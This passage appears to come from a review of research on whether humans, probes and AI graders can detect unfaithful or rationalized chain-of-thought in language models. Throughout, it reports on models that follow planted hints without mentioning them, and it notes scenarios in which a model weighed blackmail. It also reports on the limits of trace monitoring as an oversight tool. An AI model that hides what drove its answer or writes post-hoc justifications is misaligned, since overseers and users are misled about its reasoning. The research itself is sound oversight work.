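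The experiment is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it first appears. Nobody knew why the models had suggested their headlines, so the explanations that weren't deliberately false may have been unfaithful too. The deliberately false ones may also have been less sensible, so people could have ranked them lower without suspecting they were false. A non-significant difference among 99 people doesn't prove they trusted every kind of explanation equally.

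Experts have also tried to identify unfaithful traces by reading them. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two specialists in language-model reasoning labeled more than 1,000 traces from four models and judged over 300 unfaithful. Their agreement was very high, at 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers measured it after the two had discussed their disagreements and discarded any cases they couldn't resolve, so the scores don't show how often two experts would agree if they read the traces separately.

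Agreement also doesn't make the labels correct. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real reasoning can't be observed, so the annotators looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps or reasons that favored only the chosen option. In one example, the question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model explained that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators labeled the trace unfaithful, saying the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the printed trace contains no obvious reversal. They would presumably have labeled a hint-driven trace faithful if it had no suspicious signs.

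Annotators seem more likely to judge a trace unfaithful when its answer is wrong. In Shen and colleagues' counts, they did so for 52% of traces with wrong answers and 23% of traces with right answers. Angdembay and colleagues analyzed the released data, where the counts differ but the pattern is similar, at 45% and 14%. Models may rationalize more when they don't know the answer. The annotators may also have been more suspicious of traces that reached wrong answers, as Park and colleagues' participants were of verdicts they disagreed with.

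Angdembay and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed less with two annotators about which traces were unfaithful when the answer was wrong. It scored each trace for unfaithfulness without seeing the correct answer. Given one trace the annotators had labeled faithful and one they had labeled unfaithful, it scored the unfaithful one higher 83% of the time among right answers and 68% among wrong ones. These figures measure how well the model predicts the annotators' opinions, and the model and both annotators could all miss the same hidden cause.

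A more direct experiment would ask people to pick out the traces that don't mention a hint that changed the answer. These traces would come from a hint test, where researchers know which answers the hint changed. Neither Sharma nor Shen and their colleagues did this.

### People's reasons for their own choices

People also leave out influences when they explain themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked for their reasons, no one mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

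Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their choices and work out a likely reason from general beliefs, such as the belief that people choose stockings for their quality. In several of their experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons that the participants gave. That would explain why a listener finds the reasons convincing, since she would have come up with them herself. Models learn from text full of the same beliefs, which may help them write plausible reasons too.

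In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would justify choices they had never made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Otherwise they usually explained why they preferred the face in front of them, and some mentioned details that only that face had, which can't have been reasons for the original choice. The researchers call this choice blindness.

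Raters also found no reliable differences in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped choices and genuine explanations. They weren't trying to sort individual explanations into true and false, so this doesn't prove that nobody could. But listening for vagueness or low confidence would not have helped someone spot the made-up reasons. The researchers knew from the swap that the reasons were wrong, an advantage people lack in most real situations.

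### Signals inside the model

Researchers can look beyond a language model's text to its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token. They can train a small program called a probe to predict something from those numbers. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) used probes to look for hint-driven answers in three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B).

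The researchers first ran each question with and without a hint. They called a model's reasoning motivated if it switched to the hinted option, and aligned if it chose that option both times. In the invented case of the 80 answers, the 60 or more that the hint changed would be motivated and the rest aligned. For two of the three kinds of hint, the researchers also removed traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", to leave only traces that didn't mention the hint.

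They then compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the hinted question, the whole trace and the answer. A probe applied before the model had written any of its trace distinguished motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5-nano did. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In one case, Qwen switched from A to B after a hint and wrote a justification for B. GPT-5-nano classified the answer as not caused by the hint, while the probe correctly flagged the case as motivated.

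The comparison favors the probes in that Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate one for each combination of model, question set and hint, using hundreds or thousands of questions, whereas GPT-5-nano had only written instructions. A stronger reader, or one trained on similar examples, might close some of the gap. But the researchers also told GPT-5-nano exactly what the hint was and which option it favored, which people reading a trace rarely know.

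The result from before the trace is consistent with the model having chosen the hinted answer first and then argued for it, but it doesn't prove this. Every answer in the comparison matched the hint, so a probe could succeed by detecting which option the model would have chosen without the hint. A harder test also included cases in which the model went on to ignore the hint. Given one motivated case and one other case, the probes ranked the motivated one higher 65% to 82% of the time. Even there, they might have been detecting the model's uncertainty, since a hint is probably more likely to change the answer when the model is uncertain. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes rely on and whether those features help cause the motivated reasoning.

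Other probes predicted which option the hint had favored. In one test on Qwen, their accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, little better than chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. This could mean the model returned to the hint as it approached its answer. But probes could also identify the hinted option when the model hadn't followed the hint, so a hint can be present in the activations without determining the answer.

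Probes also require access to a model's activations, which ordinary users of hosted products don't have.

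## Whether readers can tell which steps affected the answer

Even when a trace mentions what produced the answer, readers who want to correct the model's reasoning have to find this among many other sentences, some of which may have had no effect on the answer.

### Logical and causal dependence

A step logically depends on an earlier one if it needs that step as a premise. It causally depends on the earlier step if removing or changing that step would change what the model writes in the later one. In the jacket example, the conclusion that the discount is 28% logically depends on the sentence saying that 72% of the price is left. But if the teacher's figure had already determined the answer, the model would have written 28% even without that sentence, so the conclusion wouldn't causally depend on it.

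A step in a reasoning trace can affect the answer without supporting any conclusion. A model continues from the text it has so far, so it might have continued differently without a remark such as "Hmm, let me think". When a trace states a fact twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, even though the argument needs that fact.

Readers follow an argument by checking whether each step depends logically on earlier ones, which they can do from the text alone. To find out whether a step affected the model's answer, someone has to change the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes.

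### Guessing which sentence mattered

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell, by reading a model's reasoning, which earlier steps a later step causally depended on. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B, two models with public traces, reasoned through 15 grade-school math problems. The researchers split each trace into sentences and chose one as the target. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target again.

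Another model rated how similar the new sentence was in meaning to the original, on a scale up to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and ignored the ratings in between. They never tested the sentence immediately before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence writes it again.

Both models ran at temperature zero, meaning they always picked the most probable next token. This removed random variation in their output, so any change in the target had to come from the deletion.

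Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a math problem and the reasoning trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to identify which one of the four would change the target sentence if deleted. As a hint, they also saw how the target sentence would begin after that deletion. The top half of scorers earned a bonus.

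Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Participants did no better if they had a background in science or technology, were familiar with reasoning traces, or spent longer on a question.

Participants' average accuracy on these 50 questions was slightly but reliably above chance, with a margin of error of about two points. A different set of questions could easily have given a different result, because accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the trace. Participants were right 37.8% of the time on R1's traces and 20.9% of the time on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, so participants tended to choose sentences that had no effect rather than guessing at random.

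Pooling people's judgments helped only a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence. According to the results section, these majority choices were right on 10 questions, or 40% of the time. The abstract gives 42%, which must be an error because 42% of 25 isn't a whole number.

Levy and colleagues' term for this agreement, a "shared illusion", may be too strong, because with only 25 questions the margin of error is nearly 20 points either way. The majority could have been right no more often than chance, or more than half the time. Still, agreement was clearly a poor guide to which sentence mattered. Lim and colleagues also found that readers don't always agree when asked to name the key step in a trace.

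### Reasoning or wording

One question shows why people did so badly. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the problem asks how many meters he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint.

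Deleting the sentence that gave the sprint length had no effect, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem itself. The result therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the length.

Deleting the "Hmm" sentence changed what the model wrote next, but probably not how it solved the problem. A sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find" could easily lead to the same multiplication and the same answer of 540 meters. This example supports the objection that the method of deleting sentences may measure a model's sensitivity to wording and not its reasoning.

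Temperature zero makes the problem worse. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of starting its next sentence with "Each" and a 49% chance of starting with "So". At temperature zero, it will always write "Each". A deletion that shifts those chances by two points will make it always write "So", although in normal use the model would behave almost as before.

Levy and colleagues tried to exclude mere differences in wording by requiring a very low similarity rating, and they checked 200 sentences by hand. Some seem to have got through anyway. In a problem about dance classes, the target was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and after the deletion the model began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25". Those look like two ways of doing the same calculation. (Most participants got this question right, so sensitivity to wording doesn't always count against readers.)

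Other deletions changed R1's reasoning as well as its wording. In a problem about buying glasses, R1 calculated a total and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted "Okay, let's see." from the beginning of the trace, R1 skipped this check and went straight to "Therefore, the total cost should be". If the arithmetic had been wrong, R1 might have missed the mistake as a result. Most participants wrongly chose a sentence containing a calculation as the one that had affected R1, although the argument made that a sensible guess.

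The objection is therefore partly right. The experiment shows that people are very poor at predicting how a deletion will change a model's next sentence. It is weaker evidence that they can't tell which steps an answer depends on, because the researchers measured changes in the next sentence, not the answer. The problems were also so easy that both models solved all of them. And without a comparison to reasoning written by people, it is hard to know how much of the difficulty is specific to AI.

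### Testing steps by resampling

Another drawback of editing a trace is that it can leave the model with text it would never have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into traces from scenarios in which a model was considering blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other traces had little effect on the model's decision, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects. A model may also restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, which makes the idea look less important than it was.

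*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished trace mostly follows explicit statements such as "the answer is X", even if the earlier steps support a different answer. If so, researchers who corrupt a trace will see the largest effects when they change the statement of the answer, even though the model may have worked the answer out elsewhere.

Resampling avoids some of these problems by letting the model continue many times from the same point in its own trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used it to measure what they call a step's advantage:

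A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and everything the model has written so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach a particular final answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability that it will do so if it continues after writing a. The advantage is how much adding the step changes the probability. In most analyses, the final answer was the one the model had given, right or wrong. The researchers estimated each probability by letting the model continue 50 times.

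They illustrate this with two steps from one model's attempt at a competition geometry problem. In the first, the model writes that the problem setup may contain an error and that it will check again. In the second, it writes that the coordinates of point A may be wrong. Both look like routine self-checks. The first had no effect on the probability that the model would reach its final answer, which was correct. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%, so its advantage was 0.42.

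This answers part of the objection to deleting sentences. A step has zero advantage if it changes the wording of what follows but not how often the model reaches the same final answer. The "Hmm" sentence in the sprint problem would probably have an advantage close to zero. Averaging over many continuations also keeps a tiny shift in probability from looking like a complete change.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points. Fifty continuations are too few to detect a change that small between two neighboring points, so they looked for places where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there. In traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, only about 2% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on, when the traces were much longer. These figures are somewhat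 low because the researchers left out changes they couldn't attribute to a single step.

### What a low advantage means

A step can be essential and still have a low advantage, because V(s) already takes into account how likely the model is to write that step. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of writing a certain step. If it writes the step, it has a 95% chance of reaching its final answer, and if it writes anything else, it has a 15% chance. Before the step, its chance is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 15% = 87%. The step's advantage is only 8 points, which is too small to count as consequential, even though the model's chance of reaching the answer is 80 points higher with the step than without it.

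Du and colleagues show that dividing the advantage by the probability of writing something else gives the larger figure (8 ÷ 0.1 = 80). They didn't use this version in their experiments because it requires deciding whether two differently worded steps are the same step.

A reasoning trace may have been necessary even if no single step changed the likely outcome. With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to reach the correct answer when continued from any point rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the model wrote more reasoning in each continuation, so the result shows that it could reliably reason its way to the answer, not that it could have answered without reasoning.

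Resampling can nevertheless help identify rationalizations. If something in the prompt has already settled the answer, the probability of that answer should be high from the start, and no later step should change it much. Du and colleagues tested this with 100 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, most forum users thought the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers added a sentence saying that an expert disagreed. Qwen3-1.7B sided with the poster 95% of the time with the added sentence and 37% of the time without it. The share of its responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15% when the sentence was added.

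We would expect this if the expert's opinion usually decided the answer and the model then wrote the trace to justify it. The evidence for this explanation comes from comparing responses to the same posts with and without the opinion. A flat line alone isn't enough, because easy math problems also produced fewer consequential steps.

Sometimes there may be no single decisive step for a reader to find. Macar and colleagues took reasoning traces in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and gave the model each of these beginnings with the same question, but without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the beginnings got longer, and the probability usually rose gradually. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word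 "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

### Whether the text reveals which steps mattered

Du and colleagues also tested how well four other language models, all from the Qwen family, could identify consequential steps by reading. For each step, a model received the question, the correct answer and the full response, and estimated the step's advantage.

The researchers scored the judges by how well they ranked consequential steps above the rest. A perfect ranking of perfectly measured steps would score 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.02. Because the researchers had only estimated each step's advantage, even an ideal judge would disagree with some of their labels. To measure the effect of this error, they used half of the continuations to predict the labels they got from the other half. These predictions scored about 0.6, which the researchers call the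 noise ceiling.

The best judge scored 0.065, roughly a ninth of the ceiling. On a separate set of competition problems, the best judge reached about a sixth of the ceiling. The judges did somewhat better than chance, so the text contains some information about which steps mattered, but they recovered very little of it.

Training helped, especially on responses that ended in a wrong answer. After training on thousands of labeled steps, the same models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those responses, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses that ended in a right answer. Among the top 0.5% of steps in each ranking, 55% to 60% of those from wrong responses were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% of those from right ones.

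One likely reason is that wrong responses contain easier targets. Small models often committed to a wrong answer only in the step that stated it, and a judge can recognize such a step without understanding the rest of the trace. An obvious mistake may also stand out more than the insight that led to a right answer. The researchers then repeated the test, this time measuring importance by whether a step made the correct answer more likely. Scores were lower overall, but relative to chance the trained models did at least as well on right responses as on wrong ones. So whether important steps are harder to spot in correct reasoning depends on the kind of importance the reader is looking for.

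These results all come from mathematics problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The judges were language models, and people might notice things that they missed, although the results from Levy and colleagues give little reason to expect it.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a stronger judge in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They looked for the smallest set of steps from which a model could still reach the right answer. They used only math problems that the model usually got wrong when it had to answer immediately, so its reasoning was clearly needed, and they removed any step that gave the answer away. Even so, the essential steps typically made up only about a quarter of the part of the trace they examined.

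Gemini 2.5 Pro read the traces and classified steps as essential or removable. It was right at most 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a separate test, it ranked the steps by importance, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones first. This left more steps than removing them in random order in all ten combinations of model and question set. The comparison isn't quite even, because the random search could try removing any step, whereas Gemini's ranking covered only steps it had already selected as influential. But a reader who understood which steps mattered should have done better.

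Probes trained on the models' activations classified the steps correctly at least 80% of the time. The researchers had used signals from inside the same models to decide which steps were essential. This may have favored the probes, so they repeated the test with other labels. If the result holds, a model's activations contain information about which steps matter that is hard to recover from its text.

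### Readable traces and useful traces

These results raise the question of whether the reasoning that helps a model is also the reasoning that people find clear. To study this, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. The training examples used different kinds of reasoning text: R1's raw traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries and explanations of those traces, and short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

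R1's raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people liked them least. The researchers had 100 people rate the traces from 1 to 5, with 25 people for each kind. For whether they could follow each step without confusion, R1's traces scored 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. (The paper calls these medians, but they look like averages, since people could give only whole numbers.)

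The program's traces also scored highest, at 4.86, for helping people understand why the model had reached its conclusion, although no model had written them. Palod and colleagues' participants made the same mistake by giving their highest ratings to arguments from a model that had played no part in producing the answers.

The program's clear, correct traces trained the small models about as badly as deliberately incorrect traces did. R1's traces may have worked better because they were longer or closer to how these models already wrote. The experiment covered only one type of question. It measured how useful the traces were for training other models, so it doesn't show which steps in R1's traces affected R1's own answers.

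Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and should write separate explanations for users. Those explanations would probably be easier to read, but they would be post-hoc, and users would have even less chance of finding out which steps affected the answer.

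## Whether expertise or an AI reader protects against persuasion

Most readers in these experiments were crowd workers or students, often by design. Palod and colleagues, for example, wanted readers who couldn't verify the answers. A radiologist reading about a scan, or a researcher reading traces from a model she has studied for months, might be much harder to persuade.

Expertise in the task means knowing the subject well enough to check the answer without the model. Expertise in AI means knowing how AI systems work and tend to fail. Expertise in a particular model means knowing from experience when that model goes wrong and what influences its answers. In the jacket example, a math teacher can work out that the discount is 28%, and a machine-learning engineer knows that models often adopt a figure from the prompt. Neither knows how often this model repeats a teacher's wrong figure. Finding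 that out takes many trials with wrong figures.

### Specialists and wrong suggestions

Doctors should be well placed to resist a wrong diagnosis, since they can diagnose patients themselves. In 2022 and early 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Working alone, they were right 73.0% of the time.

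For six more patients, the clinicians also saw predictions from a diagnostic AI system of a kind that predates language models. Three of the six predictions came from a systematically biased version of the system. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the image the system had used.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
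|---|---|
| Standard system | +2.9 |
| Standard system with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased system | −11.3 |
| Biased system with explanations | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased system's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians therefore had a chance to notice the system's bad reasons, which readers don't have when a trace leaves out a hint. Even so, accuracy was only 2.3 points higher with the explanations than without them. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher, so the explanations could have undone more than half of the damage or none of it. Perhaps most clinicians did not see a highlighted bone as a sign that the system was relying on something irrelevant.

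More experience in the task seems to help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. The very experienced radiologists resisted many more of the wrong suggestions and did no worse with the right ones, so they were better at distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more skeptical. But they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

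Other experts do seem to have simply been more skeptical. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how experienced tutors and novices recruited online made tutoring decisions with an AI's help. The novices followed the AI more and accepted more of its mistakes, but they were more accurate overall because the tutors sometimes rejected good advice. Adding written reasoning to the AI's suggestions made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong, much as one-sided explanations did for Palod and colleagues' participants.

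### Physicians and language models

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians who work in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw an answer from an assistant called CORA and passages it had retrieved from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA gave no reasoning, so the passages were the only argument for its answer.

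Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. (Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.) Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
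|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Judging CORA's answers by the passages was sensible on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought a passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. This approach failed when a passage was about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer.

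The bottom row of the table is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control which passages looked supportive. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because CORA had already persuaded them. The difference is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the passages changed anyone's mind.

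The most favorable evidence for showing specialists a model's reasoning comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. A second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and a fourth saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. The group that saw the step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group working alone and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

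Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Some cells contain two figures because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. For the list, only the top diagnosis counts.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4 was right | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was right | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
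|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 90% and 81% | 25% and 31% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% and 94% | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 88% and 75% | 63% and 80% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated GPT-4's mistakes far less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw the diagnosis without reasoning. So the reasoning doesn't appear to have helped them catch more errors. They accepted more of the correct diagnoses, but GPT-4 was also right about one more patient in 20 when it reasoned step by step. Among patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% without it, and the reasoning no longer had a statistically significant effect.

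The radiologists' result is still better than many of the results with non-specialists. The reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept right diagnoses and did not noticeably increase their acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed people raw traces. But GPT-4 was wrong about only four patients when it reasoned step by step, so one unusually persuasive or unpersuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis could have changed the result. Physicians' agreement also isn't always a sign of good reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations raised physicians' agreement with diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

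### Training in AI and experience with a model

Twenty hours of AI training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients. Their training had covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

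Physicians who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had none, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That difference is an average over all six patients, so if the errors affected only the three patients they concerned, scores on those three must have fallen by about 28 points. The errors did a lot of damage even though the physicians were trained, but the trial can't show whether the training reduced it, because there was no untrained group.

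Knowing more about AI may mostly make people more cautious. *When AI Persuades* (2026) asked people how much they trusted misleading and sound explanations from an AI. Self-described AI experts rated their trust in the misleading ones 4.21 on average, compared with 4.72 among people with little or no familiarity with AI. But the experts also trusted sound explanations less than other people did, rating them 4.59, only 0.38 above the misleading ones. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, neither a technical background nor familiarity with reasoning traces helped people identify the step that mattered.

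Experience with a particular model should be more useful, but it can also mislead. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, so anyone who judged the system by the first ten would have overestimated its reliability. Every radiologist saw the same ten, so the experiment can't measure how much harm those suggestions did. Users can learn when a model goes wrong only if they find out which of its answers were wrong, and in many jobs they find out late or never.

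Someone else can supply that knowledge. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six patients using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). It saw both kinds of information together, so it isn't clear which one helped. The ratings for individual recommendations probably mattered more, since a model's average accuracy doesn't show which of its answers are wrong.

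### Models as readers

The ratings behind that traffic light came from three other language models. If models can assess a recommendation for a physician, they might also be able to check reasoning that people find too long or too technical.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), people and models graded math solutions that had the right final answer but flawed reasoning. The researchers created the flaws in four ways: they removed a fact from the problem, so that the solution relied on a number that appeared nowhere else; shuffled the steps; deleted an essential step; or had a model write a circular argument that merely asserted the answer. Readers graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

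The 195 people in the study solved 80.8% of the problems themselves and detected 74.5% of the flawed solutions. Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but GPT-5 detected only 51.6% of the flawed solutions and the much older o1 only 25.2%. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4%.

These detection rates overstate how well people did, because people also marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, whereas no model marked down more than 9.5%. d′, which measures how well a grader tells flawed solutions from sound ones, is about 1.6 for people, at least 1.35 for GPT-5 and at least 2.3 for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5 may therefore have been about as good as people at telling them apart, but graded more leniently. The models' problems were also harder on average, because people graded only grade-school math, while the models graded more advanced problems as well.

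Nevertheless, models seem to have a specific problem grading flawed solutions that reach the right answer. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, every model noticed at least 97.4% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to answer confirmation bias, in which a model works out the answer itself, sees that the solution matches, and then overlooks or excuses flaws in the steps.

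In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and the student must find how many trucks he has. The flawed solution cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declared that the number had to be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. Its written evaluation credited the student with an equation she had never written and treated the invented principle as unnecessary wording, so the model graded an argument that it had supplied itself.

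To test whether the right answer was causing such verdicts, the researchers took flawed solutions that four models with downloadable parameters had accepted, and raised the final answer by 1. The models changed their verdicts in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. The researchers got similar results when they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations for the answer with those for the wrong number. So the answer influenced the verdict. The models showed bias by accepting the same bad steps when the answer was right, not by rejecting a wrong answer, which a grader ought to do.

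The evidence about how the graders reached their verdicts is weaker. The researchers had another model classify the graders' reasoning traces, or summaries where the full traces weren't available, and its labels matched human labels on only 74% of a sample. They also acknowledge that the traces may not reflect how the graders actually reached their verdicts. They suspect the bias comes from training that rewards right answers without checking the steps, but they didn't test this.

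People also judge arguments by their conclusions, as the penguin example showed. In this study, they did little better than chance when an argument was missing an essential step, and all the models did poorly on such arguments too. An AI reader may therefore miss the same omissions as the person it is supposed to help.

Models can also be swayed by who holds an opinion. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 were most likely to adopt a physician's wrong answer when the prompt attributed it to a specialist in the field. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that the justifications in a reasoning trace also swayed models that read it, though a more capable model largely resisted them.

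In mathematics, then, an AI reader is good at catching wrong answers but much less dependable at catching bad arguments for right ones. The jacket trace, for example, uses a made-up rounding rule to support a correct answer. A model grading it could easily work out that the discount is 28% and accept the trace despite the rule.

### AI safety researchers

None of these experiments measured how accurately AI safety researchers judge reasoning traces, although these researchers are among the people who most need to judge them well. In Howe and Carroll's study, one of the two researchers and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each rated 50 traces from 1 to 5 for how far the reasoning seemed to be working toward a conclusion already favored by the model that wrote it. Their scores were the same for 27 traces and within one point for 46. As with Shen and colleagues' annotators, this shows that the two raters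 agreed but doesn't establish that either was right.

The results for other groups can't provide an accuracy rate for safety researchers, but they suggest that a researcher who knows the subject of a trace should be better at finding wrong steps, as experienced radiologists were better at rejecting wrong suggestions. She may also be more suspicious than other readers, as the self-described AI experts were. That would help her catch rationalizations, but she might also reject more faithful traces.

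Even an expert reader cannot see a cause that the text leaves out. A safety researcher could know from earlier experiments how often a model's traces leave out such causes. That knowledge is an advantage over a crowd worker, but it doesn't come from being better at spotting suspicious prose.

The physicians' results may also make safety researchers look more vulnerable than they are. Safety researchers can often ask the AI about the same case again with one detail changed, which the physicians in these trials couldn't do, to detect influences that reading can't reveal. But they have to decide that the test is worth running. If explanations discourage researchers from checking, as they discouraged Kim and colleagues' participants from asking follow-up questions, a persuasive trace could mislead them by making a test seem unnecessary.

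An experiment could measure their accuracy directly by having safety researchers, other machine-learning engineers and crowd workers try to pick out the hint-driven answers in the same hint test. Some members of each group would first practice on traces from the same model, learning after each one whether they had been right. Comparing the groups before practice would show whether a background in AI or safety research helps, and any improvement with practice would show how much knowing the particular model helps.

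## What a trace shows about a model's honesty and goals

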